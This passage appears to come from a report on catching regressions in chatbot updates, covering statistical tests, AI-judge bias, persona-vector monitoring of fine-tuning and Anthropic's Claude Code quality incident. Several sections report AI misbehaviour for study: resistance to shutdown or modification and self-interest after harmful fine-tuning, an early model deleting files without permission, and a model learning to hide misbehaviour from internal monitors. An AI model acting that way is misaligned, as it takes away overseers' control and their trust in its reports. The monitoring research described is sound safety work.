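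Using the real product seems to help more. In a test of coding agents, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, and the share of simulated transcripts that passed for real in comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so in this case the artificial setting may not have distorted the result much. We don't know whether the same applies to emotional conversations. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, a newer version of Petri can test a model with its actual system prompt and surrounding software, which would make it much more suitable for checking prompt edits.

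### Memory across sessions, and cost

Most of these tests cover a single conversation with a new user. The Princeton researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't draw on memory, to stop one test from affecting the next. This made the comparison cleaner but left out memory, which they suspect contributes to delusions. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user created a substitute for memory by asking the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasting it into many later conversations.

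To test memory, a provider could run the story of the sister as a series of sessions and let the product save its usual notes after each one. By the fifth session, the notes might record as fact that the sister is manipulative, and a chatbot that reads this at the start has less reason to question it. The provider should also start the new version with notes saved by the old one, because existing users will have those notes when the update arrives. Giving both versions the same notes shows how each uses them, while letting each version write its own also tests what it saves.

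Long tests take a lot of labor and computing. The Princeton assistants had to copy messages by hand for 560 turns on the website, and two people graded all 1,120 replies in the audit. Automation removes most of this manual work but still requires computing. Anthropic's Petri 2.0 run used 181 scenarios and two auditors to produce 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. The computing required also grows faster than the length of the conversation, because the model has to process the whole history at every turn. If all messages are the same length, a 40-turn conversation requires the model to process about four times as much text as a 20-turn one, although storing earlier computations can reduce this work.

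A provider can save money by choosing what to test. OpenAI's alignment team has developed LASER, which OpenAI describes as a way to find the most valuable data for safety evaluations. For a small prompt edit, a provider might run a few dozen long conversations on the subjects where failures that develop slowly are most likely, and keep the full set for a new model or personality. But it shouldn't make every conversation short. In the Princeton audit, 14 conversations per version were enough to reveal a large difference, but much of it appeared only after the first ten turns.

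## How can a provider tell a real change from chance variation?

If a chatbot fails 10 test cases with the old prompt and 12 with the new one, the new prompt may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance, since its answers vary randomly. To tell which, the provider has to know how much the scores vary without an update and run enough cases to distinguish a harmful change from that variation.

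### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of test cases that a provider runs on every new version to check that it keeps the good behaviour of earlier versions. Some cases should stay fixed across versions. Whenever the provider learns of a failure, it adds a case that reproduces it, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. For the invented "warmer and more concise" edit, the paracetamol question would become a fixed case.

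Fixed test cases become less informative once people start adjusting the prompt to pass them. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models and kept the rewrites that scored highest on a set of validation questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on those questions, but only 5.2 points on questions the process had never used. A provider that edits its prompt until the test suite passes will overestimate its success in the same way.

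The suite therefore also needs fresh cases that the people who wrote the prompt haven't seen. The provider can write new ones or take them from recent conversations, and replace them regularly. These may catch faults that nobody has seen before. Both versions have to answer the same fresh cases, because a new batch may be harder than the last.

Each behaviour needs its own score, because in a combined score better formatting could offset missing warnings. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrote 25 programming prompts in three risk categories and ran them three to five times on successive Claude models. Code for databases and logins remained stable, while structured data output changed much more. A single overall score would have obscured this difference, though the trial was small and the researchers set their pass marks by intuition. A chat provider might score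 factual errors, missing warnings, sycophancy and refusals separately. *CASPER* (2026) describes scoring groups of related cases as a compromise, because a single case varies too much to prove a regression and an overall average is too coarse to reveal one.

The suite should run automatically after every change to the model, the settings or the complete text the model receives, however harmless the edit looks. Running it when nothing has changed is also useful. Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but with so few runs the difference could also have been chance.

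### Null tests and paired comparisons

A null test measures how much of a difference chance produces. The provider runs the unchanged version twice and compares the two sets of answers as if one came from an updated version. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, did this at Amazon with a small Llama model and 25,282 benchmark questions. They reran the model with the same command, then with different software and hardware, none of which should have changed its answers in theory. Yet tiny rounding errors caused the answers to between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions to switch between right and wrong. Answers from a chatbot that also samples its words at random will usually vary more.

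Suppose a provider now gives 1,000 different prompts to both versions of its chatbot, and the number of failures rises from 100 to 120. The results for each prompt are:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 20 | 80 |

An unpaired test treats the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated prompts. The average failure rate is 11%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.11 × 0.89 × 2/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The observed rise of 2 points is 1.43 standard errors. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15), so most analysts would not call the rise significant.

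McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 60 prompts whose result changed. If neither version were better, each of these would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so the provider would expect about 30 of each. Instead, 40 got worse and 20 improved. The test statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.67, which gives p ≈ 0.01. With this test, the same data provide fairly strong evidence of a regression.

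Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions, and an unpaired test counts this shared difficulty as uncertainty about the update's effect. Kübler and colleagues calculate that if a model answers half its questions correctly and its result changes on 10% of them after an update, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times too large. With a paired test, they could attribute a fall of only 0.79 points to a memory-saving change in the Llama model (p ≈ 0.00002).

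A change can have a small p-value and still be too small to matter. In the example, the 95% interval for the increase in failures runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, counts a change as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a preset minimum. That minimum could be fairly large for a missing joke, but it should be close to zero for encouragement of self-harm.

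### An unchanged average can hide many reversals

If 40 answers had got worse and 40 had improved, the failure rate would have stayed at 10% and McNemar's test would have detected no change, even though the update could have removed 40 useful warnings.

Real prompt edits can produce reversals on this scale. Mitra and Mahmud tested their rewritten prompts on 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-4o-mini corrected eight of its earlier wrong answers but missed nine questions it had previously got right, so its score fell by only one although 17 results changed. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose by one, although 13 results changed. In five of their nine combinations of model and task, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change in score.

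The researchers ran no null test, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But they affected 27–35% of the hearsay questions, far more than the maximum of 2.8% in Amazon's reruns. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the new prompts caused many of the reversals.

Predicting which good answers an update will make worse would save a provider effort. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to do this using successive versions of open models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions' word probabilities diverged were more often useful for difficult mathematics and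 code. No measure worked best everywhere, and combining them rarely helped, so running both versions is still the safer way to find answers that got worse.

To learn whether an answer has really changed, the provider has to ask the same question repeatedly. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which divides a change in score by its standard error. If the result exceeds 1.96, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the old version includes the paracetamol warning in 9 of 10 answers and the new one in 3 of 10. A simple calculation gives a standard error of 0.17 and an index of about 3.5, which indicates a real change. A fall from 9 to 7 gives an index of only 1.2, which chance could explain. Running every prompt ten times would be expensive, so a provider might do this only for serious failures and for answers that got worse in the first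 comparison, using new runs to confirm that they got worse.

### How many conversations does a test need?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to choose the size of a test by the smallest change that would alter their decision. For an unpaired comparison of failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent conversations needed with each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

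The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the change if it is real, at 80%. *AgentAssay* uses the same formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because it tests only for deterioration. That reduces the number of conversations needed by about a fifth.

Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in how often a behaviour occurs takes about 3,820 conversations per version. Large changes in common behaviours take far fewer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that distinguishing rates of 50% and 57% would take 796 answers per condition.

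Rare harm is much harder to measure. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations reported a rate of 1 in 1,300. To detect a doubling of that rate, a provider would need about 30,570 conversations with each version, and could expect 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. An AI judge that wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations would add about 300 false cases to each total and make the difference hard to see, so people would have to check the flagged conversations.

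A provider can use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same single-turn prompts and comparing the results in pairs. To detect the earlier rise from 10% to 12%, a paired test needs about 1,180 prompts if 6% of results change between versions, while an unpaired test needs 3,840 per version. Using difficult scenarios can also reduce the number of conversations needed. If they raise the old version's failure rate to 10%, the provider can detect a doubling to 20% with about 200 conversations per version, although the result won't show how often ordinary users meet the problem.

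Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would also reduce the noise, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the test would then measure a different chatbot from the one users get.

### Related questions, many behaviours and "no difference"

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Many suites contain several wordings of the same question, and a chatbot that fails one wording will often fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six wordings per question. In one comparison, the similarity between answers to the same question tripled the variance, so 180 answers were worth about 60 independent ones. Kaplan accounted for this by resampling whole questions at random, with all their wordings, and recalculating the difference between the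 versions 10,000 times to see how much it varied. If the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example had been 250 questions in four wordings each, p ≈ 0.01 could have been far too low.

Testing many behaviours creates false alarms. If a provider tests 20 independent behaviours at the 5% level, an update that changes nothing has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each behaviour must reach p < 0.0025. The regression in the earlier example would no longer count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the behaviours it flags.

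A strict correction for multiple comparisons can make a provider miss a harmful update, so the provider shouldn't apply one mechanically. It could name a few serious behaviours in advance and test each with enough cases to detect a change even after the correction. For the rest, it could use a lenient threshold and repeat any suspicious result on fresh cases. Pooling all the behaviours into one test avoids the correction, but Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that pooling works best when a decline affects many tasks. When only one task had declined, a test based on the largest drop was more likely to detect it.

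A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose 35 of 1,000 answers get worse and 30 improve. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.5, but the 90% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.8. If the provider decided beforehand that a change of less than 2 points in either direction was acceptable, it can treat the versions as equivalent at the 5% level. If its limit was 1 point, it needs more data. Even after 1,000 independent conversations without a severe failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, nearly four times the rate in the Claude study.

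### Kaplan's test with known doses of harmful training

A null test shows how a method behaves when nothing has changed, but not whether it would detect a real change. In October 2026 Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford University, tested whether a method could detect real changes by changing models by known amounts.

He used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. He gave each model three sets of prompts. The first tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would decline resources or access that its task didn't require. The second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Both had 30 questions, each worded six ways. The third was 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A larger Llama model labelled each reply as aligned or not.

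To create the doses, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the models on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training, but varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy mainly with the one trained only on correct answers, which separated the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning.

The null tests put every question twice to each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two self-interest scores for each combination typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of the 40 cases the test wrongly found a change, as expected at the 5% significance level. Running the unmodified Qwen on different servers also shifted its score by up to about 3 points, so a provider should test the original and changed versions on the same system.

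With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 points. Answers from Qwen with reasoning off and from Llama varied more, and the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so a refusal test of that size would miss most modest regressions. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

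Most of the noise, between 73% and 96%, came from the models' randomness, and only 2–16% came from the judge. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would. But he measured the judge's share by having it score the same replies twice, which detects inconsistent scoring but not mistakes the judge repeats every time.

The harmful training changed the self-interest scores as follows, in percentage points relative to the copy trained on correct advice:

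| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. When Kaplan switched reasoning off in the same models, the effect of the training was clear. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions without reasoning, but to only 2% with it.

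Letting the model reason briefly before answering masked most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the self-interest score was 20.9 points lower without reasoning and 4.7 points lower with at most 256 tokens of reasoning (roughly a few sentences). Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to mask some of the change, though this result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model did not appear to be reasoning towards bad intentions and then concealing them.

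One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. It also pushes every copy towards a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points. Whatever the cause, a provider should test an update at every reasoning setting it offers and repeat the test when it changes those settings. OpenAI made such a change in January 2026, when it shortened ChatGPT's reasoning time.

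The study also shows how an overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful copy of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment, and the drop shrank to 12 points. When a result is picked for being the largest, it often shrinks on new questions, so a provider should retest a surprising score before acting on its exact size.

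The copies trained on correct advice may be the most relevant to ordinary updates. After this training, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen without reasoning. These figures are rough because Kaplan had not planned the comparisons and the test set was small. Still, they give providers a reason to compare a new version with the one users have now, since users are affected by the whole update.

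Kaplan tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and induced the drift deliberately, mostly with a single training run per dose. He did not test a real provider's update, an edit to a system prompt or a long conversation, and his main test batteries did not cover sycophancy. Reasoning may not mask drift in large commercial chatbots as it did in these models. The study is better evidence for the testing method than for how much drift a provider should expect.

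### When an AI judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it scores, because mistakes it makes equally on both versions cancel in the comparison. This is partly right. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the true failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, the measured rate rises from 12.5% to 14%. Both measured rates are too high, and the increase is 1.5 percentage points instead of 2, but the direction is correct.

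Now suppose the new version is warmer, and its friendly wording leads the judge to catch only 65% of its failures. The judge then reports a failure rate of 12.2%, down from 12.5%, even though the chatbot has got worse. A null test can't reveal this problem, because both sets of answers come from the same version and have the same style.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often a judge's errors depend on the version being judged. Three AI judges assessed 20 pairs of coding agents, most pairing an older release with a newer one, on 250 programming tasks whose results software tests could check. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two agents. In eight, the judge's scores indicated an improvement that the software tests couldn't confirm. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' failed solutions, perhaps because these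 looked more convincing. In a separate test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a habit that the official scoring ignored.

A provider might try to correct the judge's results for the new version using error rates measured on the old one. In the example of the warm chatbot, this would change the reported 12.2% to 9.6%, which is further from the true 12%. In Li's coding data, the same kind of correction raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. His results come from a single-author preprint about agents, not chatbots, and the software tests he used as a reference can be wrong. Still, a personality update changes the kind of surface style that could sway a judge.

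Adding more AI judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because different judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that one judging model had judged wrongly with high confidence. Three language models acting as judges repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

People therefore have to grade a sample of both versions' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The sample should include answers that the AI judge passed, because it may have missed failures among them. The judge's scores can then supplement the human grades, but they might not greatly reduce the number of human grades needed. Li simulated such checks, using existing reference results in place of new human grades. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the uncertainty intervals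 by only 5%.

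## Can measurements inside the model reveal a shift earlier?

Grading enough answers to find a rare fault is expensive, and a friendly tone can sway the judge. A provider that has the model's weights can also examine the calculations that produce the answers. If those calculations changed before the answers got worse, the provider could catch a side effect during training.

A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. In the small open models that researchers often study, the list has about 4,000 numbers. The model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations depend on all the text so far, including the system prompt. A trait such as sycophancy often corresponds to a direction among the activations, meaning a particular combination of increases and decreases.

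### How to make a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find such directions. The method starts with the name and a short description of a trait, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and the model under study answers questions under both. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over each answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

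v = ā₊ − ā₋

Here ā₊ is the average for answers that show the trait, ā₋ is the average for answers that don't, and v is the persona vector. To measure the trait in a later activation a, the researcher projects it onto v:

reading = (a · v) / |v|

The dot product a · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 3) in its sycophantic answers and (2, −1) in its other answers. The persona vector is then (3, 4), with length 5. If the current chatbot's answers average (3, 1), its reading is (3×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2.6. A retrained version that averages (4, 2) has a reading of 4.0. The sycophantic answers have a reading of 5.4 and the others 0.4, so retraining has moved the chatbot from 44% to 72% of the way between the other answers and the sycophantic ones.

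Now suppose another version averages (7, −2). Its activations have moved more than three times as far as the first version's, but its reading is still 2.6, the same as the current chatbot's, because the movement is at a right angle to the sycophancy vector. To detect this change, the provider would need a vector for whichever trait did change, so it has to guess in advance which traits an update might affect.

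Even a well-chosen trait may not yield a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method fails for some traits, presumably because a model that refuses to show a trait produces no examples of it. A vector from a related fine-tuned model could sometimes be used instead.

### Predicting the effect of training data

As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note in *The Assistant Axis*, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. They also used the vectors to predict such changes and to flag training data likely to cause them.

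A provider could screen its data this way before training a warmer personality. It would run each warm example answer through the current model, take a sycophancy reading, and compare it with the reading for the model's own answer to the same question. People could then review only the examples with the largest increases, perhaps 100 out of 5,000, though some of these might be harmless.

Screening the data may also reveal problems too small to show up in the answers. Kaplan describes a related method called CANARY, whose author claims that harmful examples have no visible effect on a model's output if they make up less than 7.5% of the training data. But a change that never affects an answer may not matter to users.

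### Monitoring a model during fine-tuning

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal readings could warn of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. For each model, they found directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They took readings just before the model began its answer, so the monitor needed no generated text.

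The researchers fine-tuned every model three times on each of seven datasets. They calibrated the monitor on four of them: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. They tested it on the other three, which contained risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences did not misalign these models.

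Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model converted these movements into a predicted share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. To check whether the alarm was right, the researchers had GPT-4o grade actual answers from the same checkpoints.

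In the test runs, 217 of 468 checkpoints exceeded the 6% limit. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the others. All five false alarms came from runs that later exceeded the limit.

However, the monitor rarely gave much advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the measurable change in answers four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and after it four times. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The longest average lead was ten steps, for Llama trained on financial advice. The monitor's main benefit is therefore to save computation, since a provider can take quick readings throughout training and run the more demanding behavioural tests when the monitor raises an alarm.

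Harmless training can also move the activations a long way. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones. The monitor still wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints, because it used the pattern across all seven traits. In the main test, a monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" wrongly flagged 25.5%.

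Kaplan took the same seven readings on his medical models. The readings moved as the share of harmful training grew, even where answers given after reasoning hardly changed. But training on correct medical advice alone also moved Qwen's power-seeking reading, without making its behaviour less aligned. Adding harmful advice moved the reading further, but only by about half as much. A provider should therefore expect an ordinary personality update to move its readings, and needs to know how much harmless updates move them before treating a change as a warning.

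### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model moves from its default character, which doesn't require naming a particular fault in advance. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers averaged the activations for each role and found the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the default assistant was near one end of this direction, close to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and fantastical or theatrical characters were at the other end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

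The researchers then had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chatbots stayed near their default character when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. In the conversation about the distant sister, an emotional message might push the model away from its default and a practical question might bring it back.

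Coding may be more prone to drift than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift across 23 frontier models in long coding sessions, although the models were continuing transcripts they had not produced.

Drift is also an imperfect sign of harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, measured their position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The further a model was from its default, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default, so an alarm based only on distance would treat them the same, even though models complied more often as the demon.

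The researchers also tried to limit drift with a method called activation capping. They set a minimum reading on the axis and, whenever an activation's reading fell below it, added just enough of the Assistant direction to raise it to that minimum. For example, if the minimum is 2 and the reading is 1.4, the method adds 0.6.

In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The evidence on vulnerable users is limited to a few case studies. With capping, Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusion, and Llama treated suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The case studies replayed the original user messages, so they don't show how the user would have responded to the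 better answers. A cap might also interfere with a playful personality that the provider wants.

### False alarms, related traits and new models

The model computes its activations anyway, so a projection adds very little computation. A provider could measure every candidate version and every turn of a conversation. It might also be able to reuse the same vectors as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken early in pre-training could still steer the finished model. The experiment covered four traits. It tested steering, and the vectors might be less reliable for monitoring.

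An alarm that takes little compute can still create a lot of work when harm is rare. False alarms could far outnumber real failures, as with an AI judge, and people would have to check the flagged conversations.

The choice of traits also affects what the monitor misses. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven traits with others, including warmth, formality and humour, the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 36.9%. A provider that tracked only the warmth it was trying to add could overlook any harm that came with it. Providers can also miss traits they haven't thought to track. Nobody would have thought to make a vector for ChatGPT's goblins before someone noticed them.

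Readings for different traits often move together. In the same study, a single combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation between training runs. A higher sycophancy reading might therefore reflect a change in another trait. How much the readings overlap may depend on the traits, since Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues that found roughly independent vectors for five broad dimensions of personality. But warmth and sycophancy, the pair that matters most for a friendlier chatbot, have proved hard to separate.

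Such overlaps also complicate attempts to use the vectors to prevent side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a method that adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the weights need to change less to produce the trait. The method only partly suppressed the unwanted traits. It also affected safety, perhaps because the vectors overlap with the model's tendency to refuse. Safety mostly improved, except when Llama was steered against sycophancy. Each result came from a single run.

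A monitor that works on one model may fail on another. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on smaller models. It transferred well to Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in a Qwen model of the same size. After they recalibrated it on the Qwen model, it missed 16.4% of them. If a model was misaligned at the start, even recalibration didn't make the monitor reliable.

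Calibrating the monitor also requires examples of the failure. When the researchers removed most of the datasets that caused misalignment, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. To build a similar monitor for sycophancy, a provider would probably have to train some sycophantic versions first. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, so its results may not apply to failures like GPT-4o's.

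### Use by providers

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a provider holding back an update because of a persona-vector reading. In the nearest example, Anthropic used persona vectors in its pre-release assessment of a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic did limit access to this model, but mainly because the model could find and exploit security flaws.

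The assessment used persona vectors to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening the vectors for "cautious" and "perfectionist" made the model deliberate more and take fewer such actions. But strengthening an internal feature linked to unsafe code also stopped the model from searching for login credentials, often by making it refuse. A high reading for a feature linked to bad behavior can therefore mean the model is more likely to avoid that behavior.

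Anthropic also monitored internal features linked to deception, reward hacking and other concerns in samples from reinforcement learning. It flagged transcripts with unusually high readings, used Claude to remove uninteresting cases, and had people review the most concerning ones. The company sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the readings as a reward signal. That was probably wise, because a model rewarded for low readings might learn to misbehave without raising them.

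## How can a regression be found in live traffic and traced to its cause?

Some side effects don't show up in any test a provider runs before release. The provider then has to notice them among millions of ordinary conversations and work out which recent change caused them. In spring 2026 this took Anthropic more than six weeks, while users complained that its coding tool was getting worse.

### Three changes to Claude Code

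Claude Code is a program in which Claude reads, edits and tests software for the user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its quality to three changes, which also affected two related products. The API worked normally, so the fault lay in the software around the models rather than in their weights.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected | Result |
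|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

At high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long to answer that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so it made medium the default, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss in quality. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Most people still kept the default, and Anthropic eventually restored the higher default.

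The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so Claude can refer back to why it made each edit. To make resuming a session faster, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The program instead deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

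Of the three, the length limits are the most similar to the prompt edits discussed so far. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (tool calls are steps such as opening a file or running a command) and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

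Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance, so the drop could be a false alarm. This is less likely because both models' scores fell, and withdrawing one line of a prompt has so little downside that weak evidence justified it.

### Why the complaints looked like normal variation

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. From outside, the three changes looked like one long, inconsistent decline because they affected different users at different times. Users who had chosen their own effort setting would not have been affected by the lower default, and those who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug. The lower default and the bug overlapped for only 12 days, and none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16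 April.

Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the problems harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in public versions. The bug had already gone unnoticed in human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use within the company. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm its cause. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 all the relevant code to review, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

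These faults occurred in a coding product, where regressions are comparatively easy to measure because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chatbots have the same layers that failed here. People often return to a personal conversation after more than an hour, the condition that triggered the bug, and a 100-word limit is a stricter form of the invented instruction to be "more concise". A similar fault in a chatbot could last longer before anyone traced it, because leaving out a warning about paracetamol doesn't make a program fail, and the user may like the shorter answer.

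### Removing 80% of the prompt

Three months later, Anthropic removed over 80% of the same prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, as it reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Staff had read transcripts of their own work and found requests with contradictory instructions, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Some of these instructions came from the system prompt, and others from saved guidance or the user. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to match the style of the surrounding code.

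Anthropic cites "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" as evidence that the removal was safe. It gives no scores and doesn't say how small a loss those evaluations could have detected. Internal tests had also shown no regression from the length limits. Anthropic could also learn little about changes in manner from coding evaluations.

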